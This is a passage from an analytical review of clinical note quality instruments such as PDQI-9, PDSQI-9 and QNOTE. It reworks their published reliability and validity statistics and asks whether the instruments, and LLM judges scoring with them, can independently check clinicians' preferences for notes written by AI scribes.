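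If the halo explanation is right, and raters decide that they like a note and then give it nine high scores, the total would measure little more than their preference. It would then be a weak independent check on win rates.

A low alpha is not always a defect, because a note can be accurate but badly organized. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, which introduces another instrument, treats content, structure and language as complementary parts of quality rather than signs of a single underlying trait. Its total score is a practical summary. On this view, developers should expect some items to be nearly unrelated, and evaluators should look at the items separately.

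The factor analysis of PDSQI-9 supports this view. Four factors explained 58% of the variance in the scores. The largest, which explained 23% of the total variance, combined citations, organization, brevity and part of usefulness. The other three each mostly reflected a single item: clarity (13%), accuracy (12%) and thoroughness (10%). (The paper's main text gives 39%, 22%, 21% and 18%, but its appendix shows that these are shares of the 58%.) A loading is roughly the correlation between an item and a factor. Accuracy had a loading of 0.98 on its own factor and only 0.14 on the factor that included organization, so how well organized a summary was is a poor guide to its accuracy.

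If the same held for ordinary drafts, clinicians who chose notes by layout would learn almost nothing about the notes' accuracy. But the separation may partly come from how the team produced the summaries. To get a wide range of quality, they gave the models random mixtures of good instructions and instructions to make particular mistakes. A prompt could therefore make a summary inaccurate without affecting its organization. In ordinary use, a visit that is hard to follow might make a summary both disorganized and inaccurate.

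The team also reports an alpha of 0.879, which is hard to reconcile with four largely separate factors. The appendix gives the eigenvalues of the correlations between the eight items in the factor analysis. The largest is 2.648, and it sets an upper limit on alpha for those data:

8/7 × (1 − 1/2.648) ≈ 0.71

The higher figure presumably comes from arranging the ratings differently. The paper also reports an alpha for each item, which is possible only if alpha is calculated across raters, and most of these alphas are identical to its figures for agreement between raters. The 0.879 may therefore reflect agreement among raters more than consistency among items, so it is weak evidence that the PDSQI-9 items measure one thing.

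### How far raters agree

Developers usually report agreement between raters as an intraclass correlation (ICC). For one rater:

ICC = variance between notes / (variance between notes + error variance)

The error variance covers everything that makes raters differ about a particular note, from inattention to honest disagreement. Averaging the scores of k raters cancels some of this error and divides its variance by k. Suppose the variance between notes is 4 and the error variance is 3. One rater's score then has an ICC of 4/7, or 0.57. The average of five raters' scores has an ICC of 4/(4 + 3/5), or 0.87, even though the individual raters are no more reliable.

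A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many raters it averages over. The PDSQI-9 team reports 0.867 for a form called ICC(3,k), in which the k stands for averaging. Seven physicians took part and produced 779 ratings, but two of them were senior physicians who scored only a subset, and the reliability results refer to five evaluators. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of an average into that of a single rater:

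reliability of one rater = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

With R = 0.867 and k = 5, this gives 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which supports the conversion. This statistic is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha and is calculated from the disagreements between individual raters.

A hospital that has one clinician score each summary can therefore expect a reliability closer to 0.57 than to 0.87, even if the clinician is as well trained as the study's raters. More than two fifths of the variance in the scores would be noise. This noise is a serious problem when deciding which of two particular summaries is better, but it matters less when comparing two systems' average scores over hundreds of summaries.

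The same conversion for the separate items shows large differences between them:

| PDSQI-9 item | Average of five raters (published) | One rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Organized | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Synthesized | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Raters agreed most about citations and brevity, which are easy to see on the page. Single-rater reliability was much lower for accuracy and thoroughness, the items most relevant to safety. This is partly because an ICC measures the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, so when the texts hardly differ, even small disagreements between raters lower it. These summaries differed little, since nearly all were comprehensible and the median accuracy score was 5.

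ICC(3,k) also ignores differences in strictness, so two raters count as perfectly consistent even if one always scores two points below the other. This doesn't matter if the same people rate both systems. But if strict raters happen to get one system's notes and lenient raters the other's, the comparison is unfair even if ICC(3,k) is high.

The 2012 study of PDQI-9 found an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.91. The PDSQI-9 paper describes its own result as comparable, but the two results are comparable only if both are for ratings averaged over similar numbers of raters. For example, if 0.83 were the reliability of ratings averaged over seven physicians, the reliability of one physician's ratings would be about 0.41.

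Burke, Hoang and colleagues (2014) tested their instrument, QNOTE, on 300 notes, three for each of 100 outpatients with type 2 diabetes. Eight general internists and eight family physicians rated the notes. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the total QNOTE score was 0.82 (0.80 to 0.84). The physicians also gave each note an overall rating, and their agreement on it was only 0.24. Burke and colleagues concluded that QNOTE performed better than the overall rating.

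The gap between 0.82 and 0.24 exaggerates the advantage of rating a note part by part over making one overall judgment, as a preference does, because the two figures are different statistics. The 0.24 is a Fleiss kappa, which treats scores as unordered categories, so a disagreement between neighbouring grades counts as much as one between the best and the worst. The 0.82 is an ICC, which gives partial credit for close scores and can rise further when scores are averaged over raters. Fierce Healthcare's *New tool effective in evaluating quality of clinical notes* reports that the sixteen physicians worked in four equal groups. If the 0.82 describes the average of a group of four, one rater's reliability would be about 0.53. QNOTE may well still be more reliable than a global rating, because averaging many small judgments removes noise.

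### What the developers checked the scores against

Raters could agree perfectly without measuring quality. The PDQI-9 study looked for criterion evidence using three admission notes, three progress notes and three discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programs served as the "gold standard" group, and 24 attending physicians and chief residents made up the second group. Both groups scored each note on PDQI-9 and gave it a one-item rating called General Impression.

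The correlations between the PDQI-9 total and General Impression ranged from −0.678 to 0.856. A negative value is surprising because it means that higher totals went with worse impressions. The developers calculated a separate correlation for each note, apparently across the physicians who had rated it, which probably explains the negative value. A correlation within one note can't reflect differences in quality between notes, only whether the physicians who gave that note a higher total than their colleagues also had a better impression of it. With only seven physicians, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.678 would turn up roughly one time in ten even if the two ratings were unrelated.

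For judging note generators, it matters more whether better notes get higher totals. The developers' second test came closer to checking this. They compared PDQI-9 scores for the notes with the best and worst General Impression and found a clear difference (t = 9.3, p = 0.003). They called this discriminant validity, as the PDSQI-9 team later did for a similar test, and both teams meant that scores differ between good and bad texts. Neither comparison tests for discriminant validity in the stricter sense, so the scores could still depend on irrelevant features such as layout.

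Both of the 2012 tests depended on General Impression, which limits how independent PDQI-9 can be of a win rate. A clinician who prefers note A to note B has in effect formed two general impressions and reported which was better. The developers kept PDQI-9 partly because its totals agreed with such impressions. If physicians are too easily impressed by tidy notes, their General Impression ratings will share that bias, and testing PDQI-9 against those ratings will not reveal it.

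PDQI-9 is more than a preference rating. Its raters worked through nine items with the chart in front of them, and a physician who has spent eight minutes with a patient's history may form a better impression than one who compares two drafts between appointments. But both measures partly reflect the rater's general impression of the note, so a system may win on both because raters like its style. A win on preference but a loss on PDQI-9 is harder to dismiss, because the shared impression should have made the two results more likely to agree.

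The QNOTE study instead used a global rating as an alternative to the instrument, not as the standard for validating it. Physicians gave the notes an average score of 52 when rating them as a whole and 65 when rating their parts with QNOTE. Burke and colleagues had no third measure to show which score was more accurate, so the main evidence for QNOTE's validity is its content, which came from interviews with people who write and use notes.

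*Electronic health records improve clinical note quality* later used QNOTE to score the notes of 100 diabetes patients from before and after their clinics switched from handwritten to electronic records. Scores rose after the switch, which offers some further support for QNOTE if electronic notes are better. But electronic templates also prompt clinicians to fill in standard sections, and QNOTE gives points for those sections. A language model that has learned the usual headings could gain points in the same way.

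The PDSQI-9 team deliberately included bad summaries, which gave them a standard that did not depend on anyone's impression. GPT-4o wrote 100 summaries, and two smaller open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B, wrote 50 each. The small models received only "anti-rules", instructions to introduce faults such as invented facts and omissions. Physicians scored their summaries clearly lower than those GPT-4o wrote from error-free prompts (p < 0.001).

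This validation is the most independent of preference of the three, but it is also an easy test. The good and bad summaries were written by different models as well as differing in the planted faults, so the scores could have reflected the models' general competence rather than those faults. Products that a hospital would seriously consider are likely to be much closer in quality. A harder test would be to plant one wrong dose in an otherwise good summary and measure how far the accuracy score fell.

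The team also checked whether scores fell as the task got harder. Summaries of longer source notes scored lower for thoroughness (a correlation of −0.31 with length), brevity (−0.20) and organization (−0.19). These correlations are weak but in the expected direction.

| Instrument | Main standard in the validation study | Overlap with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| PDQI-9 | The same physicians' General Impression of each note | Large, since a preference compares two such impressions |
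| QNOTE | Content from interviews, with a global rating as the rival | Smaller, since raters judge named parts of the note |
| PDSQI-9 | Summaries made good or bad on purpose | Small for the standard itself, though physicians still judge items such as usefulness |

None of the three validation studies compared scores with patient outcomes. That would have been difficult, because a note has only a small influence on a patient's health and a study would need many patients to detect it. PSNet (2014), a patient safety site run by a US government agency, summarizes a study that compared the quality of notes with the quality of care. The notes were written by general internists, cardiologists and endocrinologists about patients with diabetes or coronary artery disease. The investigators expected better notes to go with better care, but did not find this. Some of the evidence of good care, such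 as laboratory values, was elsewhere in the electronic record, so a doctor could treat a patient well and still write a poor note. A higher score on one of these instruments is evidence of a better document, but it doesn't show that the patient benefits.

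## How well the instruments work on notes written by AI

Evaluators of ambient scribes often use PDQI-9, but seldom with its original items or under its original conditions. In the 2012 study, physicians who had the patient's full chart scored nine hospital notes by other clinicians. A company that replaces two of the items and asks users to score its scribe's drafts can't cite that study as evidence that its scores are trustworthy. The changed form may work just as well, but somebody has to test it.

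### Changes to the items

Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared recordings of 49 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics with the notes the clinicians wrote themselves. Other teams adapted the form for notes written by AI. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, had physicians and psychologists at Norwegian rehabilitation centres each rate one note a scribe had drafted for them. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, tested a scribe that listens to consultations in Arabic or English and writes the note in English. A ten-item version of the form appears in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*.

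| Version | Items dropped | Items redefined or added | Validated again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA | Up-to-date, useful | 18 further elements, such as a medication list and diagnoses | No |
| Rehabilitation | Up-to-date | "Synthesized" redefined | No |
| Ten-item | Up-to-date | "Free from hallucination" and "free from bias" added | Sometimes called validated |
| Arabic-English | Up-to-date, synthesized | "Free from hallucination" and "translated accurately to English" added | No, as its developers acknowledge |

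Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, call the ten-item version they used "validated", but they report no reliability figures for it, and a single doctor did the scoring.

There are good reasons for most of the changes. A rater who has only the recording of one visit can't tell whether a note contains the latest test results, so it makes sense to drop "up-to-date". The original form also has no separate item for invented content. But each change alters what the total measures. On PDQI-9, a rater who spots an invented dose marks the note down for accuracy. On the ten-item version, the same dose can lower the scores for both accuracy and hallucination, so factual correctness counts for a fifth of the total instead of a ninth.

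The rehabilitation version changed the "synthesized" item, making it closer to a preference. The original item concerns whether the author understands the patient and can plan care. Because the author was now software, Engan and colleagues asked whether the note reflected the rater's own understanding of the patient. A note that repeats the clinician's misunderstanding therefore gets full marks. The notes averaged 4.3 out of 5, but in a separate survey, seven of 30 clinicians disagreed at least slightly with the statement that they had no problem with the quality of the scribe's output. One clinician reported that the scribe sometimes listed medications nobody had mentioned.

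Even raters who have a transcript can give high scores to notes with many gaps. On the PDQI-9, the VA notes averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.7 for thoroughness. But only 21 of the 49 accurately reflected the issues the clinician had raised, and only 15 included the biomedical information the patient had brought up. Weiner and colleagues found these problems through yes-or-no checks they had added to the form.

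### Whether raters agree

*One note in three* reports that Walker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between two raters' PDQI-9 totals on 220 emergency department notes, which doctors had written with or without a human scribe. One rater's score barely predicted the other's. If a single rating is that unreliable, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that an evaluator would have to average about 53 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. The totals also failed to separate good notes from poor ones (p = 0.342), though the test's degrees of freedom imply only 38 observations. This result may not apply to outpatient notes written by AI, since it came from emergency notes written by people, but the good results from 2012 may not apply to them either.

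In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, two resident physicians scored each of 31 summaries written by a language model on eight PDQI items. Their scores were identical 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.19. Raters who use only the top of the scale often match by chance, so the share of identical scores can be high even when kappa is low. For example, two people who each give a 5 three quarters of the time and a 4 otherwise, without reading anything, would match on 62.5% of the notes on average.

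Researchers sometimes report another index, rWG, that can make agreement look even better:

rWG = 1 − (observed variance of the ratings / variance of uniform ratings)

The uniform ratings are what raters would give if they chose every score equally often. On a five-point scale their variance is 2, because the squared distances from the middle score are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. If one rater gives a note 4 and another gives it 5, the observed variance is 0.5 and rWG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. By convention, values above 0.7 count as high agreement.

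Suppose the first rater gives note A a 5 and note B a 4, while the second gives A a 4 and B a 5. Each note has an rWG of 0.75, yet the raters disagree about which note is better. If both chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin, the average rWG would be higher, at 0.875. rWG measures agreement relative to raters who use the whole scale at random, which is a very low standard when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5.

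rWG does answer a reasonable question, namely whether raters give the same note similar scores. A hospital that only wants to know whether notes are acceptable might care about that more than about their order. But anyone checking a win rate needs to know which of two notes is better, and for that the raters have to rank notes alike.

The number of points on the rating scale also affects how often evaluators agree. *One note in three* cites a 2025 evaluation framework for ambient scribes by Wang and colleagues, separate from the 2024 LLaMA-Clinic study, in which agreement changed when five-point ratings were converted to three-point ones. This could happen if, for example, an analyst merges 4 and 5 into one category. Raters who gave a 4 and a 5 would then count as agreeing, while raters who gave a 3 and a 4 would still disagree.

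The scoring procedure can also raise agreement. When Khan and colleagues' two evaluators differed by two points or more on an item, they reviewed the note again and reconciled their scores. This may well improve the final scores, but agreement after reconciliation isn't evidence that the evaluators would have agreed on their own. Other studies, such as *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, can't estimate agreement because only one person did the scoring.

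The broadest criticism of PDQI-9 comes from Suki, a scribe company. Its *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* presents a 2026 white paper in which reviewers scored 84 paired notes from two candidate models, in internal medicine, oncology, paediatrics and orthopaedic surgery. The company reports that the reviewers could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, that even their accuracy scores were unreliable, and that the same raters "flip-flopped" depending on which model had written the note. Suki's *The broken ruler* adds that two reviewers of the same note agreed no more often than a coin flip.

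Suki sells products that hospitals judge with the instrument it is criticizing. It is also exploring a new rubric, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*, so it could benefit if people lose confidence in the old one. The announcement gives no agreement coefficients, and its comparison to a coin flip is a poor substitute, because the residents who scored the call summaries matched more often than a coin would and were still barely better than chance. Still, Suki's result is consistent with those from the call summaries and the emergency notes. The company also argues that a wrong dose in a well-organized note can leave the score unchanged. That is too strong for the accuracy item, provided the rater notices the dose, but about right for a total out of 45.

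The instrument can still be useful for comparing groups of notes. *One note in three* reports that in the study of 11 scribe products and 18 human note-takers, the AI notes scored lower than the human notes on all ten domains of a modified PDQI-9. Averaging over many raters can reveal a difference that the noise in one person's scores would hide.

### Scores near the top of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that better work can hardly raise them. Draper and colleagues encountered one when they tested seven commercial scribes on recordings of eight consultations performed by actors. Five of the products had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50. Yet every product made errors, and the median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products.

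Four doctors also rated how serious each error was, and the team combined their ratings into an "Impact Score". The ten-item totals correlated only weakly with this score. The accuracy item alone correlated more strongly, which is a good reason to report accuracy separately.

High scores are common in other studies. Khan and colleagues' scribe averaged 42.4 out of 45 on Arabic consultations. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* produced good to excellent notes, despite persistent omissions. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared 18 pairs of notes, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes gained most on organization (4.67 against 3.89) and had the higher total despite scoring slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against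 4.83).

QNOTE has the same problem. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* compares medical students' notes with and without a scribe, and the median score for the medications section was 100 out of 100 in both cases. At least half of the notes written without the scribe already had full marks for that section, so the scribe could not have raised the median.

A ceiling effect also lowers reliability. If scores crowd near the top of the scale, reducing the variance between notes from 4 to 1 while the error variance stays at 3, the single-rater ICC drops from 0.57 to 0.25, even though the raters are as careful as before.

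The main problem with using these instruments to check win rates is that clinicians can still prefer one of two notes that both score near the maximum. If a preference-trained scribe wins 65% of comparisons with its predecessor and both average 46 out of 50, the scores alone can't show whether the clinicians chose on grounds unrelated to quality or the new notes are better in ways the scale is too coarse to register.

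Scores don't always cluster near the maximum. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports a mean of 36.2 out of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.9 for notes from simulated visits. Harder cases, stricter raters or worse software could each explain the difference.

### Language models as raters

Physicians needed about ten minutes to score one summary on PDSQI-9, which is expensive if a hospital wants to test every new version of a model. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, gave the task to LLM judges instead. Each judge received the patient's earlier notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor who would read it, and the scoring rules. The team used 160 of the 200 summaries from the original PDSQI-9 study for development and the other 40 for testing. They compared five designs:

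- Instructions alone.
- Instructions with up to five scored examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the physicians' scores.
- DPO after fine-tuning. The chosen response was the physicians' median scores, and the rejected one was the same scores with a point added to each.
- A discussion between several models, with another model in charge of the final score.

| Judge | Design | ICC with physicians |
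|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Five examples | 0.82 |
| o3-mini | Instructions alone | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | Discussion | 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Instructions alone | 0.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions alone | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.56 |

The best judge was o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. It took 22 seconds and cost five cents per summary, compared with an estimated $50 for a physician. Preference training (DPO) helped the small Llama model a lot and the larger Mixtral hardly at all. Croxford and colleagues designed the DPO pairs to make judges less lenient, but DPO raised the fine-tuned Llama's typical score from two points below the physicians' to level with theirs, so greater strictness doesn't explain the better agreement.

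The discussions did not help, partly because they led the models to give high scores. For one summary, the physicians' median score for organization was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave it a 3 because one statement was out of sequence. In the discussion, both agents praised the chronological order, and the summary got a 5.

The ICC of 0.82 is high, but it is the reliability of the average of two medians, one from seven physicians and one from seven runs of the judge. Converted to the agreement between one median and the other, it is about 0.69, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 that the team also reports. Like the ICC in the original PDSQI-9 study, it also does not account for differences in strictness, and o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher. That matters if a hospital requires a minimum score, because one point on the thoroughness item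 can separate a summary with a serious omission from one without.

The published confidence interval, 0.77 to 0.85, is also too narrow for 40 summaries, which would give roughly 0.66 to 0.90. It fits about 320 cases, which is 40 summaries times the eight items scored on a five-point scale. If the team pooled the items, some of the agreement comes from differences between items. For example, if the physicians and the judge both gave nearly every summary a 5 for comprehensibility and a 3 for synthesis, the ICC would be high even if they disagreed about which summaries were better.

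The deliberately faulty summaries in the original set also made agreement easier, because many of the differences in quality were large. Croxford and colleagues report that replacing one physician with o3-mini did not significantly change the group's reliability, but six physicians remained, so even a mediocre replacement might not have changed it much. Their results are good evidence that a model can reproduce physicians' scores on summaries of widely varying quality, but weaker evidence that it can identify the better of two competent drafts.

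### Errors that LLM judges miss

A judge can agree with physicians overall and still miss a whole class of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of notes that differed by a single error. One note in each pair was complete according to a list of facts from the transcript. The other either lacked one of those facts (293 pairs) or contained an added or altered one (202 pairs). The judge scored each note separately against the transcript. The clean note's win rate is the share of pairs in which it scored higher than the flawed one, with each tie counted as half a win.

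Across eight judge designs, the clean note's win rate was 0.79 to 0.94 against a twin with an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 against a twin with a missing fact. Even the best design reached only 0.68 for the most clinically important omissions. When that design judged notes one at a time, as it would in practice, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

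The obvious remedies did not produce a usable detector. Telling the judges to check for completeness made them flag more notes of both kinds. Asking them eight times instead of once helped slightly, and an automated search for better prompts found no improvement that carried over to new consultations. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to detect than added facts because an omission leaves no text in the note for the judge to check against the transcript.

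The remedy that worked was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. When separate model calls handled these steps, they flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes. A single prompt covering all the steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions still missed most omissions, particularly when a fact left out of one section appeared under another heading.

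The listing method resembles the way the team built its test, which might have given it an unfair advantage. But a separate procedure, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, ordered the omission pairs about equally well. A physician also agreed with the listing method on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed, though that physician was one of the authors.

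A more serious limitation is that the eight designs answered without reasoning first. When the team allowed reasoning with the listing-procedure prompt, the win rate for the clean note on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67. Croxford and colleagues' best judge was a reasoning model with detailed scoring rules, so it may notice more than these judges did, but their study doesn't settle this because they did not remove facts one at a time. Agreement with physicians is also a doubtful standard here. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They did about equally badly on factual errors, so people may not share the judges' particular weakness on omissions.

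### When one judge supplies both measures

When the same LLM judge chooses between two notes and scores both on PDSQI-9, a higher score for the preferred note doesn't independently confirm the preference, even though PDSQI-9 is a validated instrument. The judge has the same blind spots in both tasks. If it fails to detect a missing allergy when comparing the notes, it will probably miss it again when scoring them for thoroughness.

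Agreement between a judge's preferences and the same judge's scores can be misleading, as a simple model shows. Suppose a judge's opinion of a note is the sum of the note's true quality, the judge's taste for something irrelevant, such as a certain layout, and random noise. Let these be uncorrelated, with variances of 1, 3 and 1. If the same judge forms one opinion for the preference and another for the score, only the noise differs between them, so their correlation is (1 + 3)/5, or 0.8. But each opinion's correlation with quality is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A second judge with equally strong but unrelated tastes would have a correlation of only 1/5 with the first, which would alert the developer to the problem.

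Preference training makes the problem worse because a model trained on the judge's choices learns the judge's biases along with whatever the judge gets right, and both the win rate and the instrument score then go up. In Savage and colleagues' study, GPT-4 similarly wrote the preferred summaries and later graded the results.

Item-by-item questions help if they make the judge check something it would otherwise skip, such as whether each statement has a citation. Using a model from another company may also help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Fox and colleagues ran most of their tests on a GPT model, then repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model. The win rate for the clean note was at least 0.95 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.55 and 0.68 when it was an omission. If a developer took preferences from one of these models and scores from the other, the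 two could agree because neither model had detected what was missing.

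## Studies that collected both a preference and a quality score

Few researchers have asked the same clinicians which of two notes they prefer and how good each note is. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, published in October 2025 by Erin Palm and colleagues from the scribe company Suki, comes closest to a direct test. Their raters preferred notes by Suki's software to notes by physicians, 47% to 39%, but gave the software's notes a lower average score, 4.20 against 4.25 out of 5. The detailed figures don't fully support the conclusion that the win rate favoured the worse notes.

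### Suki's software against five physicians

The team screened 930 recorded visits and kept the 126 that were in English, had usable sound, ran for at least a minute and contained nothing that could identify the patient. From these they drew 20 visits in each of five fields: general medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, orthopaedic surgery, and adult cardiology. They dropped three obstetrics and gynaecology visits because those telehealth recordings lacked the patient's voice, which left 97.

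For each visit, Suki's software wrote one note and a physician in the relevant specialty wrote another. The physician had the same recording and transcript as the software and had not treated the patient. This avoids a common unfairness, since a treating clinician knows things that nobody said aloud. But one physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so the study compares the software with only five people.

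Two clinicians from the specialty then read both notes without knowing who or what had written them, and could consult the recording and the transcript. They scored ten items from 1 to 5, marked whether the note contained a hallucination, and said which note they preferred or that they liked both equally. Eight items come from PDQI-9, and the team added two, on whether the note suits the specialty and whether it is fair. The table runs from the AI notes' largest lead to their largest deficit.

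| Item | AI notes | Physicians' notes | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 4.22 | 3.80 | +0.43 | <0.001 |
| Organized | 4.19 | 4.01 | +0.18 | 0.03 |
| Comprehensible | 4.26 | 4.19 | +0.06 | 0.38 |
| Useful | 4.05 | 4.03 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| Fair | 4.83 | 4.82 | +0.01 | 0.70 |
| Suits the specialty | 4.29 | 4.38 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Synthesized | 4.09 | 4.22 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.13 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
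| Internally consistent | 4.31 | 4.47 | −0.16 | 0.004 |
| Succinct | 3.72 | 4.40 | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Average of all ten | 4.20 | 4.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The AI notes covered more than the physicians' notes but were more rambling. They were also slightly less accurate and contradicted themselves slightly more often. Raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes (p = 0.01).

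### Counting the preferences again

The paper's preference table lists 74 choices for the physicians' notes, 89 for the AI notes, and a "difference" of 26, or 14%. The 26 is almost certainly the number of ties, because the difference between 89 and 74 is 15, while 26 is 14% of 189, the sum of all three numbers. Two raters for each of 97 visits should have made 194 choices, so five are unaccounted for.

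Excluding ties, the AI notes won 89 of 163 comparisons, or 54.6%. Counting each tie as half a win makes the win rate 54.0%. A sign test on the 163 comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.27, meaning that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. The test overstates the evidence for the AI notes because it treats all 163 choices as independent, although two raters judged each pair of notes and the same physician wrote all the comparison notes in a specialty.

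The paper also gives percentages for each of the ten raters. Converted back into counts, they add up to exactly 74 and 89, and they show how much the specialties differed:

| Specialty | Preferred the AI note | Preferred the physician's note | AI win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 22 | 8 | 73% |
| General medicine | 21 | 8 | 72% |
| Cardiology | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Paediatrics | 16 | 22 | 42% |
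| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 6 | 26 | 19% |

No specialty had a win rate close to the overall 54.6%. Without obstetrics and gynaecology, the AI notes lead 83 to 48, a win rate of 63% that would rarely occur by chance. The software may have handled the obstetrics and gynaecology visits badly, or the physician who wrote the competing notes may have been unusually good at writing them. We can't tell which, because each specialty had only one physician author. Treating the five specialties as five observations gives an average win rate of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 25% to 86%. A hospital could therefore learn very little from these results about whether clinicians in general prefer Suki's notes to physicians' notes.

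### How much the average score depends on succinctness

The physicians' lead in the average score is also small, at half a point out of 50 over all ten items. It exists only because the AI notes did so badly on succinctness. Without that item, the AI notes average about 4.25 and the physicians' notes about 4.23, which puts the AI notes ahead, as they were in the preference.

The physicians would keep their lead unless succinctness counted for less than a quarter as much as each other item. They also lead without the two added items, by 4.16 to 4.10 on the eight PDQI-9 items alone. Even if succinctness is dropped, the AI notes still score lower on accuracy and internal consistency, which matter more to a patient than length does. Still, whether the score contradicts the preference depends on how much a note should be marked down for wordiness, and PDQI-9's equal weights don't settle that.

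The p-value of 0.04 for the average may also be unreliable. The published p-values for the separate items imply roughly how much each gap could vary by chance. If the ten gaps varied independently, their average would have a standard error of about 0.023, close to the 0.024 implied by a gap of 0.05 with p = 0.04. But scores on PDQI-9 items usually rise and fall together. An average correlation of 0.3 between the gaps would almost double the standard error and put the p-value somewhere between 0.25 and 0.3. This reconstruction is rough because the paper gives only "<0.001" for two of the items, but it suggests that the difference in scores may be no better established than the difference in preferences.

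If both differences are close to zero, their opposite signs mean little, because two measures of a true tie can easily differ in sign by chance.

### Agreement within specialties

Palm and colleagues report that the preferences and the quality scores agreed within specialties. Raters in general medicine, orthopaedics and cardiology tended to favour the AI notes on both measures, and raters in the other two specialties tended to favour the physicians' notes on both.

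The totals can still disagree because a count of preferences ignores the size of each win, as in the earlier example of the hospital that replaces its scribe. Suppose the AI notes scored 0.1 points higher in the three specialties that preferred them (60 visits) and 0.3 points lower in the other two (37 visits). The AI notes would win most of the comparisons, but the physicians' notes would score about 0.05 points higher on average, which is the gap that the team found.

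So the study is better evidence that preferences and PDQI-9 scores agree than that they diverge. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because each rater gave both judgments about the same two notes, and few people will score a note highly and then choose the other one. The labels may also have increased the agreement. Raters saw the notes as "Model 1" and "Model 2", and a caption in the paper identifies Model 1 as the software. If the labels stayed the same from visit to visit, a rater could form an opinion of Model 1 early and apply it to later visits.

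The hallucination results are the more serious sign that preference and quality diverge. Raters found hallucinations in the AI notes about one and a half times as often as in the physicians' notes, yet chose the AI notes at least as often. The published figures do not show whether raters who saw a hallucination preferred the note that contained it. The team has the data to check this, and the result would be more informative than anything in the paper's preference table. The hallucination flags should be treated with some caution, because the agreement figure of 0.94 is an rWG and Suki's later white paper reported that reviewers could not agree on what counted as a hallucination.

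The choice of comparison notes also matters. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored higher on PDQI-9 items than notes clinicians had written in the course of their work. The AI notes' lead on thoroughness was 0.61 points, compared with 0.43 in Suki's study, where the physicians' only task was to write a good note. The ambient scribe trial collected no preferences for the same pairs. Suki's notes date from October 2024, and the team described them as somewhat outdated a year later.

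### Physicians compare summaries

The first comparisons of this kind used shorter texts. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes after showing it examples of each task. Ten physicians compared its summaries with medical experts' summaries, using 100 pairs for each kind of text. They favoured GPT-4 in 36% of judgments and the experts in 19%, and saw no difference in 45%. Excluding ties, GPT-4's win rate was 65%.

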